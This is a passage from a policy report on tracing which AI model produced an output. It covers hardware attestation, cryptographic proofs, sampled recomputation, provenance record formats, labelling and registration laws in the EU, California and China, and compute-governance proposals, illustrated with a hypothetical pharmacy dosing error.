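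Protection slows some workloads more than others. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that it added less than 1% to response times for a model with about 32 billion weights and long inputs. Tinfoil (2026) reports an overhead of 33–38% in tests by the think tank Pour Demain, which ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight graphics processors. However, the testers had also attached software that reads the model's internal activity. An inspector could accept that delay during an audit more easily than a company could for every customer.

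### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A company could use one to show that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights while keeping the weights private. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the company to one set of weights without disclosing them. It then produces a proof for each answer, which anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check.

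Checking can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose the company says that multiplying A by B gives C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3], C = [4 6; 10 12]

The checker picks a random list of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies it by B to get (2, 7). Multiplying that by A gives (16, 34), and multiplying the original list by C gives the same result, so the claim passes. If the company had written 13 instead of 12, the last step would have given (16, 36). For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method needs 64 billion multiplications, while this check needs 48 million. Proof systems use related random checks, along with cryptography that keeps the matrices hidden.

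Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran an earlier system called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token calculation by GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion weights, took an average of 526 seconds on an ordinary processor.

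Newer systems are considerably faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token for zkLLM and 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths for its own method. At those rates, a proof covering 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights would take about 16 minutes with zkLLM and 15 to 24 seconds with Sable. Some of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve does hide them, and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight that the model actually uses. That is still slow for a live service. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a proving time on each processor that is about 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt on a fast server.

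*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many processors can produce proofs at once. This shortens the wait but still requires paying for all the processors. The verification procedure also compares the committed weights with the model identity that the company announced.

Song considers a mismatch in arithmetic a more fundamental problem than cost. Full proof systems usually cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while the deployed model uses rounded decimals. The two versions can give different answers, and when they do, an honest company cannot prove the answer its customer received.

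Song's alternative lets the service run normally and afterwards proves only a random sample of the calculation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the software checks k random parts, the chance of missing every error is (1 − σ)ᵏ. With half the work wrong and 105 checks, that chance is about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. It has to be extremely small because a dishonest company could keep producing proofs in private and publish only one that happened to miss the errors.

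However, sampling weakens the guarantee. At Song's default settings, a company could skip almost half of the calculation, or replace almost half of the generated tokens, and still pass. The test is adequate for catching a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, but the paper explicitly excludes small changes, such as one altered digit in a dose, from its guarantee. Lowering the threshold from almost half to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even in a lighter mode, which tolerates a higher chance of error than the default, a proof took 450 seconds of graphics processor time for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

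### Recomputing a sample of answers

An overseer who has the weights can avoid most of this overhead by rerunning a random sample of the questions. The service records each question, its settings and random seed, and perhaps a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. The overseer reruns the sample on separate hardware and compares the results, allowing for small differences in arithmetic.

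Suppose the company secretly sends 10% of its questions to a cheaper model. If the overseer reruns 50 randomly chosen questions and can recognise every substitution, the chance of missing them all is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the company substitutes the model for only 1% of questions, the chance rises to about 61%. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread substitution but often misses rare cases. It also provides little evidence about any answer outside the sample.

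*TensorCommitments* (2026) tested TOPLOC, which uses fingerprints of a model's internal calculations. TOPLOC added 141 milliseconds of work for the provider, but the checker needed about 71 gigabytes of graphics memory to run the model again. TensorCommitments' own method took the provider 98.6 milliseconds and needed no graphics processor for checking, but it does not prove that the whole calculation was correct. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also gives up full proof for speed, checking a random path through the model's calculations in about 12 milliseconds.

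Song objects that customers of a private model cannot repeat its answers because they lack the weights, hidden prompts and random seed. The pharmacies lack these, but an investigator with legal powers could demand all three and then repeat the answer in question instead of sampling. If model c41f gave the same tenfold error with the recorded seed, that would support the company's account, though another version of the model might make the same mistake. If it gave the correct dose several times, the company would have to explain the discrepancy.

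### A proposed format for the whole chain

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, March 2026), an individual author's proposal, sets out a format to connect every stage from training data to a signed answer. It describes five signed records.

| Record | Main contents | Link to the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A root hash covering every document, licences, results of screening | None |
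| Model weights | A hash of the weights, the version and the architecture | A hash of the training data record |
| Quantisation, if any | Hashes of the original and compressed weights, the method and tool, rounding errors by layer | A hash of the weights record |
| Deployment | A hash of the deployed weights, a public key for checking answers, the hardware's attestation | A hash of the weights or quantisation record |
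| Answer | Hashes of the question, answer and weights, the time, a sequence number | The deployment's identifier |

The pharmacist's software would receive the last record along with the answer. The investigator could follow the links back from that record, checking each signature and hash. The sequence numbers might also reveal deletions. If the company's log skipped from answer 847,292 to answer 847,294, the investigator could ask what had happened to answer 847,293.

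Sharif's format has several gaps that matter in this case. The weights record has no field for a base model, so it would not show that DoseChart came from another developer's model. The answer record has no separate field for the system prompt or the temperature. The deployment record can hold the hardware's attestation, but the listed steps for verifying the full chain do not include checking it. An investigator who followed only those steps would be relying on the provider's own signatures, and Song says that signed receipts in general come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

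Delay could also make an answer harder to check. Sharif recommends replacing the keys that sign answers at least monthly and keeping each old public key online for another 30 days. After that, it stays in the provider's archive. If the child's parents complained three months later, the investigator might have to ask the provider for the key, unless the pharmacy had saved a copy.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft. The author of this one intends it for the standards track, but that does not mean that the IETF has adopted it. Drafts are valid for at most six months, and the March version was due to expire on 2 October 2026. Its front page says to cite it only as work in progress. A regulator could borrow its ideas but could not treat it as an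 agreed standard.

Other proposals use different formats. A July draft on the IETF (2026) website defines a receipt that contains the model's identity and hashes of the input and output. Software inside a trusted execution environment signs the receipt after each answer. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a signature that connects a response to a model identifier and a provider. It is also meant to show whether the party named on a response had authorised the service that sent it, which would be useful against unofficial resellers. If companies adopted different formats, one checking tool might not be able to read all their records.

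### What an overseer still has to trust

Attestation requires trusting the company's hardware supplier instead of the company's word. The chip maker controls the keys at the top of the certificate chain and writes much of the firmware. CENSUS, a security company that tested protected graphics processors, found firmware that outsiders could not verify and a signing process that concentrated trust in the vendors. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises caution and recommends adopting the technology only when the expected benefits exceed the development costs.

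The concentration is greatest when one company does everything. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praised much of Apple's design, but noted that attestation offered users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the keys. Apple has since begun running some of its requests on Google's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that components which could leak user data if compromised now need attestations rooted in at least two independent vendors. This requirement makes it harder for a single supplier to vouch for a false report. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) lists a security chip from Google alongside protected hardware from Intel and NVIDIA.

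The reference value needs a trustworthy source too. If the drug-information company alone decides which measurement counts as correct, a match shows only that the server is running what the company chose. The overseer also needs to know what the measured program does, because a program could load the approved weights, pass customers' questions to another model elsewhere, and still match the reference value. Someone independent has to read the code, rebuild it and confirm that the result has the published measurement.

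Services differ widely in how much they let outsiders verify. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent assessment, rates Tinfoil Stage 1 after finding that the settings its operator could change did not affect how prompts were handled. It leaves another service at Stage 0 because that service's attestation did not reveal enough to check the code. Both services could truthfully advertise that they use trusted execution environments.

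Physical access to the machine is the remaining weakness. Researchers who had it have broken the protections of trusted execution environments. Chip makers have generally replied that they do not promise their products will resist such attacks, and Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude these attacks from their framework. Apple does plan for an attacker with physical access. It photographs the components of its servers before sealing them, fits tamper switches and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers reach the data centre. For the machines at Google, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware.

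These measures assume that the operator wants to keep attackers out. In the pharmacy case, the operator is the company under investigation, and it would have unlimited access to a server in its own building. An attestation from an unrelated cloud provider's data centre would be better evidence, because the company could not easily get physical access to the machine and the provider would have little reason to help it lie.

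## What does the law require to be recorded about deployed models?

The drug-information company has little reason to pay for attestation or signed answers unless a customer or a law requires them. Laws in the EU, California and China already require AI companies to keep or publish some records. Depending on the law, a company must record that a piece of content is synthetic, which system made it, which models the company has released, or how it built them. None of these laws expressly requires evidence of which weights a server had loaded when it gave an answer.

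The pharmacist saved the dosing chart on 3 June 2026, two months before the main EU and Californian marking duties began. To see what the laws could do for an investigator, suppose the same accident happens in 2029, when all of them apply.

### That content is synthetic

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI made it. The duty began on 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for systems already on the market.

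The company would therefore have to mark both the chart and the written answer about the child's dose. But the mark only has to show that the content is artificial. Two competing assistants could use the same mark, just as every image generator uses the same digitalSourceType code, so the investigator would still not know which model made the mistake.

The European Commission has published a voluntary code with practical steps for complying with Article 50, covering both the companies that build generative systems and those that use them (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The chairs of the group that drafted the code's marking rules describe them as aligned with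 California's law (California Senate, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). A company that sells in both places may therefore embed California's more detailed record everywhere, although Article 50 does not require the company to name the system.

### Which system made the content

California does require the name. SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, obliges AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems generate. As the California Business and Professions Code's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally set it out, the disclosure contains:

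- the provider's name;
- the system's name and version number;
- the time and date of creation or alteration;
- a unique identifier.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the start of the Act to 2 August 2026. The state changed the Act again less than two months after it took effect. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced the changes on 30 September, and the main one, SB 1000, applied immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that the hidden disclosure must still include the system's name, "version information" and the other items. The disclosure must now also show whether the system created the content or only altered it.

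The term "version information" replaced "version number", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The new wording is looser, but both terms refer to the version of the system, not the model. The company could therefore comply by writing "DoseChart 2.1" on the chart, regardless of which weights its servers had loaded under that name. C2PA's AI disclosure can hold more detail, but the Act does not require the company to use it.

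The unique identifier may be more useful, because the investigator could use it to find one entry in the company's deployment log. However, the disclosure rules do not require a log that connects identifiers to weights. The company may also provide the required details through a link to a permanent website, which it controls.

The Act originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, which would have excluded most specialist products. SB 1000 extended it to any generative system that is publicly accessible in California. It is unclear whether that includes an assistant sold only to pharmacies. The Act does not apply to text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so it could cover the chart but not the sentence that misled the pharmacist.

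Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their system made or altered a file and displays any information it finds about the system. An investigator could upload the chart without asking the company for access to its records. SB 1000 lets a small provider direct people to another company's tool instead of building one.

The same amendment dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. In the committee's analysis, the bill's author argues that visible labels imply that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content is authentic. That is a reasonable objection to labels for the public, and the hidden record, which is the part an investigator needs, remains in place.

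China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies require both visible labels and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. The hidden label must contain:

- the content's attributes, meaning information that it is AI-generated;
- the name or code of the service provider;
- a number for that piece of content.

China's rules do not require the hidden label to name a model or version. Like California's identifier, the content number would help identify the model only if the company kept a log linking the two. The visible labelling rules do cover text, so the assistant's written answer could need a notice that AI produced it.

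### What platforms must preserve

California's rules for platforms begin on 1 January 2027. They apply to social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. AB 853 introduced these duties, and a second law signed on 30 September 2026 rewrote them. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must:

- detect provenance data connected with the content it distributes;
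- show users whether such data exists, whether there is a digital signature, and the name of the AI system, if applicable;
- let users inspect the available information about the system;
- avoid knowingly stripping that information or a digital signature, to the extent that this is technically feasible.

These duties cover only data in a format that follows, or works with, a widely adopted standard. They directly address the loss of provenance data in the Washington Post's and Indicator's tests. A social network that removed the dosing chart's Content Credential by default would have trouble arguing that it did so unknowingly. It could still argue that resizing the image made it infeasible to preserve the credential, although C2PA already lets a platform sign a new manifest and list the original as an ingredient.

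Under the 2026 wording, a platform may satisfy the inspection duty by displaying the information, by linking to another site that displays it, or by offering a download in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. The first two options may not give an investigator a manifest whose signature they can check themselves. Anyone who needs the manifest as evidence might have to request the original from the platform, and AB 2713 sets no period for keeping it.

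Chinese platforms must look for the hidden label, show users a warning when they find it, and add a content number and their own name or code. An investigator could use these additions to identify the platform that spread the chart, but not to learn anything more about the model.

### Which models a company has released

Another California law, SB 53, applies to frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses, the kinds of output it produces and restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

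These reports give an overseer a dated public list of major releases, but they do not list the businesses that use each model. The drug-information company would not have to file a report, because fine-tuning an open-weight model on pharmacy questions does not make the company a frontier developer.

The EU is creating a register of AI systems, not models. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, a provider must register a high-risk system in certain listed areas, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, before putting it on the market or into service. An entry gives the provider, the trade name, any other reference needed to identify the system, its purpose and whether it is still in use. It has no field for a base model or a hash.

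The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Drug information for pharmacies is not one of the listed fields. The assistant might still count as high-risk if its dosing advice made it a medical device that needs an outside assessment, but Article 49 does not require such systems to be registered. The assistant could therefore be missing from the EU's AI register even though it can cause a child to receive ten times the right dose.

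China comes closer to registering the model behind a product. Generative services that could influence public opinion must file with the authorities before they launch, while apps that rely on a model someone else has filed go through a simpler registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024. It tells apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use. Under that kind of rule, Cursor would have had to identify its base model at launch if it had called a filed model directly. It is less clear what a company must disclose if it has retrained the model and files the result as its own. A filing number also identifies an approved service, not an exact set of weights. An assistant sold only to pharmacies might fall outside the system because it does not serve the general public.

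### How the company built the model

The AI Act requires the most detailed records for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required their developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation covers the model's architecture, size, release date and training process. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which compares 39 language models for German public bodies, treats a provider's transparency as something buyers should assess.

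A voluntary code for general-purpose models, separate from the one on marking content, goes further. Its documentation form has entries for any earlier model that the developer modified and for evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash. If both are filled in, a regulator could identify a released model and its parent. But the Act does not require the hash, and the code asks for evidence of authenticity only "where available".

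Two limits matter in the pharmacy case. First, developers who release open-weight models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the requirements to keep technical documentation and inform downstream companies, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the training data summary. Second, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if its own training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor would probably have passed that threshold, since it says about three-quarters of the computing work came after the base model was trained, but the drug-information company would fall far short.

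If the assistant counted as high-risk, the company would have to prepare a separate technical file for regulators and keep it for ten years. The file would have to describe any pre-trained systems from other suppliers and how the company used or modified them. This is the strongest requirement in any of these laws to record a model's lineage. The company would have to name its open-weight base model to regulators, but not to the pharmacies.

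CalMatters' *SB 53* describes a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes performance. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data. If the company had trained its assistant on 50,000 answers from another company's model, it should disclose that it used synthetic data, but it might not name the model that generated the data.

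### The laws and the investigator's five facts

The table shows how far each duty would help the investigator.

| Duty | Identity | Lineage | Running model | Output | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking (Article 50) | None | None | None | Shows that AI made it | None |
| EU general-purpose model documentation | Description of the model, with a hash only in the voluntary form | Training process and data, with the parent model in the voluntary form | None | None | Models on the market, but not the services that use them |
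| EU high-risk rules | Name and version of the system | Pre-trained systems from other suppliers | None | Event logs, kept for at least six months | A register for the listed fields |
| California AI Transparency Act | Name and version of the system | None | None | Links an image, video or audio file to a provider and system | None |
| California SB 53 | Description of each frontier release | None | None | None | Frontier releases only |
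| California training data rule | None | Summary of datasets | None | None | None |
| China's labelling measures | None | None | None | Links content to a provider | None |
| China's filing rules | Name and number of the filed model | The filed model behind an app | None | None | Services that have to file |

The table's column for the running model is empty, so a company could comply with every duty listed and still have no evidence that its servers had loaded the model it described. The EU's logging requirement comes closest, because high-risk systems must record events that help to identify risks and monitor their operation. A company could include the hash of the model's weights in each log entry, but the Act does not explicitly require this.

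The California and China rules in the output column link content to a provider, and California's also link it to the system. Neither set of rules links content to particular model weights.

### Updates under one name

California's Act requires the hidden disclosure to include version information but does not define when a company must change that information. If the company replaced DoseChart's 8-bit weights with a cheaper 4-bit copy under the same version number, the investigator could not detect the change from the disclosure.

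Other laws set a threshold for when a changed model needs a new report or assessment. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis, a developer needs a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification, and its technical file must describe relevant changes. These rules cover a major retraining, but someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to judge whether a smaller change is substantial.

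Frequent updates make the judgement harder. A developer that deployed new weights every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does with Composer, would release 144 versions in 30 days. Each version might differ only slightly from the one before it, but the last could behave very differently from the first.

To solve this, overseers need the company to keep a dated private log with a new identifier for every change to the weights or the system prompt, but they don't need a report on each change. Deciding which changes are substantial could then wait until an investigator had a reason to ask.

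### Models that stay inside the company

Developers also use models they have not released, for example to write code, generate training data or check another model's answers. A law that applies only after a model's public release will not cover these models.

SB 53 is the main exception. Large frontier developers must cover catastrophic risk from internal use in their published safety frameworks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that developers must submit "rolling summaries" of their internal risk assessments. The state would learn something about the dangers of unreleased models but would not necessarily receive a list of them, and the duty does not extend to ordinary harms such as a wrong dose.

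The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market. Its recitals, which explain how to read the Act, exclude models that developers use only for their own internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the drug-information company used an unreleased model to draft its marketing plans, that model would probably be outside the Act's documentation duties. A model that checked every dose before the pharmacist saw it would be harder to exclude, because the service would depend on it.

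For high-risk systems, the Act also applies when a company builds the system for its own use. An employer that developed a tool to rank job applicants would have to register it even if no other company ever used it.

### Open-weight models that others run

The developer of the open-weight model may not know that the drug-information company exists. No law in the table requires the developer to keep a list of services that use the published weights. SB 1000 expressly does not require a provider to monitor what its licensees do with a system. But if a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report what it did. If the provider gets no satisfactory report, it must tell the state's attorney general.

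This process concerns disclosures in generated media. It would not tell the investigator who else runs the same base model.

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 853 also bars sites that host model weights from knowingly offering a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. In August 2026, The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* warned that the draft of SB 1000, by removing the million-user threshold, would extend this rule from about a dozen large companies' models to almost anyone's. It predicted that hosting sites would respond with filters, regional blocks or a requirement that uploaders attest to compliance.

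The Build also expresses doubt that the disclosure rule can work for open weights, because people who run a model on their own computers control the software that adds the disclosure. The law applies only where compliance is technically feasible. That exception either removes most of the duty for open-weight models or makes publishing them very risky, and the text does not make clear which. The drug-information company is an easier case because it built and sells the finished service. Regulators can therefore hold it responsible for the service's records whatever the original developer did.

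### A public register of deployed models

None of these duties produces a general list of which models are running where. A public register could provide one if each company entered its product, the model it uses, the base model that model was built from, and the dates of use.

Such a register would be most useful after the investigator had found the fault. If the company had licensed model c41f to a hospital chain, a search for that model would reveal the second deployment before another patient was hurt. Regulators already trace batches of faulty medicines and car parts to everyone who received them. The register would also make it easier to count the harm one model causes across many deployments, Sidhu and colleagues' unsolved problem. Buyers could see what a product was built on before they paid for it. And if the law required entries before launch, a company could not wait until after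 an accident to choose a convenient base model to name.

Companies can object that the register would expose trade secrets. Competitors could learn a good deal about a company's costs and plans from a list of its base models, update dates and customers. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Developers must keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. Companies have a weaker case for keeping a base model's name secret than a customer list, since outsiders can sometimes work out the name, as they did with Composer 2.

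Security is a better reason to withhold some entries. Anyone who discovered a flaw in one model could use a public list to find every hospital and bank that relied on it. Defenders could use the same list to warn those organisations, which is an argument for letting regulators see it even if the public cannot. SB 53 allows redactions to protect cybersecurity, public safety and national security as well as trade secrets. The EU's register will have a restricted section for systems used in policing and migration.

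Privacy depends on how detailed the records are. An entry showing that a company runs c41f need not contain any personal data, but a record of every answer would, because the pharmacist's questions contain patients' details. California's platform rules reflect this distinction, as AB 2713 does not require platforms to keep or display personal information. A register could record only deployments and leave individual answers in the company's logs, where an investigator with legal authority could request them.

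The last objection is that keeping records takes work. A large company could automate 144 entries a month, but a volunteer who shares a fine-tuned model might stop sharing it. Exempting services with few users would help volunteers, but it would also exempt a specialist medical product with a few hundred customers. A threshold based on how the model is used, as in the EU's high-risk list, would match the risk better, provided the list included uses such as advice on doses.

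These objections mostly concern publishing records rather than keeping them. A company could publish the product's name, version and dates of use, and give the regulator the hash, the base model and the list of customers in confidence. The regulator would still need to check some entries. In the pharmacy case, it could ask the hospital chain to hash its copy of the model and compare the result with the company's filing.

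## How could provenance records be linked to oversight of computing power?

Registers and signed provenance records contain only what companies choose to declare, so a regulator cannot use them to check a model that a company left out. Hardware is a separate source of evidence, because an undeclared model still has to run on chips that someone made, sold and supplied with electricity.

Suppose the drug-information company's signed records account for 16 graphics processors running DoseChart 2.1, but its cloud provider has been billing it for 24. The other eight may be idle or running an old model for a single customer. The bill does not show which, but the investigator now knows to ask about them. Compute governance, the oversight of AI through chips, data centres and cloud services, applies the same reasoning on a much larger scale. Most of its proposals are meant to enforce rules on training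 very large models, so they only partly fit the pharmacy case.

### Records kept by cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, examines whether companies that rent out computing power could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. These companies would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce rules. Verification would include confirming who the customer is, classifying the work (for example, as training) and adding up the computing power used.

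Computation is usually measured in operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A computing provider can use its billing data to estimate how many operations a customer ran. For example, an NVIDIA H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1,000 of them running for 30 days at 40% of full speed perform about 10²⁴ operations. A regulator could compare that estimate with the figure the developer reported.

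A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but the customer's software determines which weights the chips load. Billing records can therefore be used to check how much computing a company says it did, but not which model it says it ran. If a company owns its data centre, there are no provider records to check.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that checks on customers suit training better than everyday use of a model. Large training runs come from a few identifiable customers who book chips for weeks. A service that answers questions handles huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other software.

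### Shavit's scheme for verifying training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a three-part method for governments to find large training runs that break agreed rules.

- On the chip: at random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses work, copies the weights in its memory to storage and records a hash of them. Because large models are split across many chips, each snapshot covers only a piece of the model.
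- At the data centre: the developer keeps a "training transcript" for each model, containing the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. For every snapshot, the developer must produce a transcript that explains it.
- In the supply chain: governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting from the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

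Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips, or have them sent to a neutral site. They check the serial number, read the log and look for signs of tampering. If a log contains a hash that did not come from any declared training run, the developer has trained something it did not report, which a signed record alone could never show.

The number of inspections depends on how many chips the run used. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip would reveal the run, and p is the chance of detection that the inspectors want, they need about n inspections:

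n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit projects a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations for a 280-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The run would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 H100s, a random chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of those used. Each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a 30-day monitoring period. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a q of about 0.3%, so a 90% chance of detection requires 771 inspections a year. The table gives the figures for other runs.

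| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year for 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion weights (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla with a trillion weights (projected) | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit assumed a worldwide total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate rises in proportion to the number of chips, so 50 million chips would require about 1,160 inspectors.

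These odds apply only to runs at least twice the size of the legal threshold. A snapshot from the first half of such a run does not prove that the developer broke the law, because training could have stopped at the threshold.

Nobody appears to have built the full system. Shavit presents it as a high-level design meant to isolate the problems researchers still have to solve. Chipmakers already include some of the necessary parts, such as hardware that accepts only signed firmware.

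### Checking a training record

A transcript is useful only if inspectors can tell a true one from an invented one. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, so a method called Proof-of-Learning repeats a few short stretches. The inspector loads one set of intermediate weights, trains on the recorded data for a fixed number of steps, and compares the result with the next recorded set. Suppose two weights are 0.500 and 0.200 in the record, and 0.503 and 0.204 in the repeat. The distance between the recorded and repeated weights is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. If small hardware differences could explain a distance of up to 0.01, the stretch passes.

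Later researchers showed that forged records could pass the original version of this test. Shavit's proposal also needs a stricter test, because Proof-of-Learning was meant to settle who owns a model and so assumes the forger is an outsider who never saw the real transcript. A developer hiding a forbidden training run has the real transcript and might spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. No one had a provably secure method for that situation.

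A few months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. One of their methods makes the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training, which makes it harder to invent a false training history afterwards. Another relies on models temporarily fitting recent training examples unusually well. If a developer did train on certain documents just before saving some intermediate weights, as it claims, those weights should predict the documents better than similar documents the model had not seen.

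In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of forgeries, including every known attack from the Proof-of-Learning literature. These results are the best experimental support for any part of the scheme, although they can't rule out attacks nobody has thought of yet.

These tests could help reveal distillation, which comparisons of weights detect poorly. If the drug-information company had trained on 50,000 answers from another company's model and left them out of its records, an investigator who suspected this could test whether the intermediate weights fitted those answers unusually well. This would work only if the company had kept the intermediate weights, which no current law requires.

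### Guarantees built into chips

Other researchers want the hardware to produce the evidence. The main proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a powerful AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This processor could count operations, check a model's architecture or limit the size of a dataset, and prove the result without revealing the developer's secrets.

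*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system with two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. Chipmakers could build them into new chips or retrofit them to existing ones. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

A guarantee processor is attractive for provenance because the company would no longer write the record of its own training run. But an overseer would have to trust whoever designed and built the processor, as with any attestation.

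FlexHEGs are still concepts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that some readers will find the idea excessive and others will think it would come too late, and that one group may be right. It also argues that partial versions would be worthwhile. A less secure version could help a government regulate its own companies, since a domestic regulator has other ways to catch cheating. Even a few prototypes would allow model evaluations that rival countries could both verify.

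### Agreements between countries and between companies

Countries that distrust each other cannot rely on one kind of chip, especially if one of them makes it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore describes six layers of verification. One operates on the chip, some use equipment outside it, and the rest depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The mechanisms include certificates in which the hardware records the work it did, taps on the network between servers, repeats of a sample of the work, and sensors that estimate how much computing took place from physical measurements. Falsifying a chip's log is much riskier if the log also has to agree with the network traffic, the physical measurements and what employees know.

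This framework covers large-scale deployment of models as well as training, so it is closer to the investigator's problem than Shavit's scheme is. It also includes an analysis of reproducing a model's answers exactly. Exact reproduction would make it easier to rerun the pharmacist's question and compare the dose.

In 2026, attention turned to agreements between AI companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies show the public how much of their computing power goes into making models more capable. Each company would log every piece of work in a database, with its type, the chips and hours it used, and the model or data involved. The paper's sample database has a category for internal use and lists a model called "m6-preview". The log would therefore cover models that a company uses but has never released, which most of the laws on deployed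 models miss.

The sample database identifies each model only by name, with no column for a hash of its weights. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

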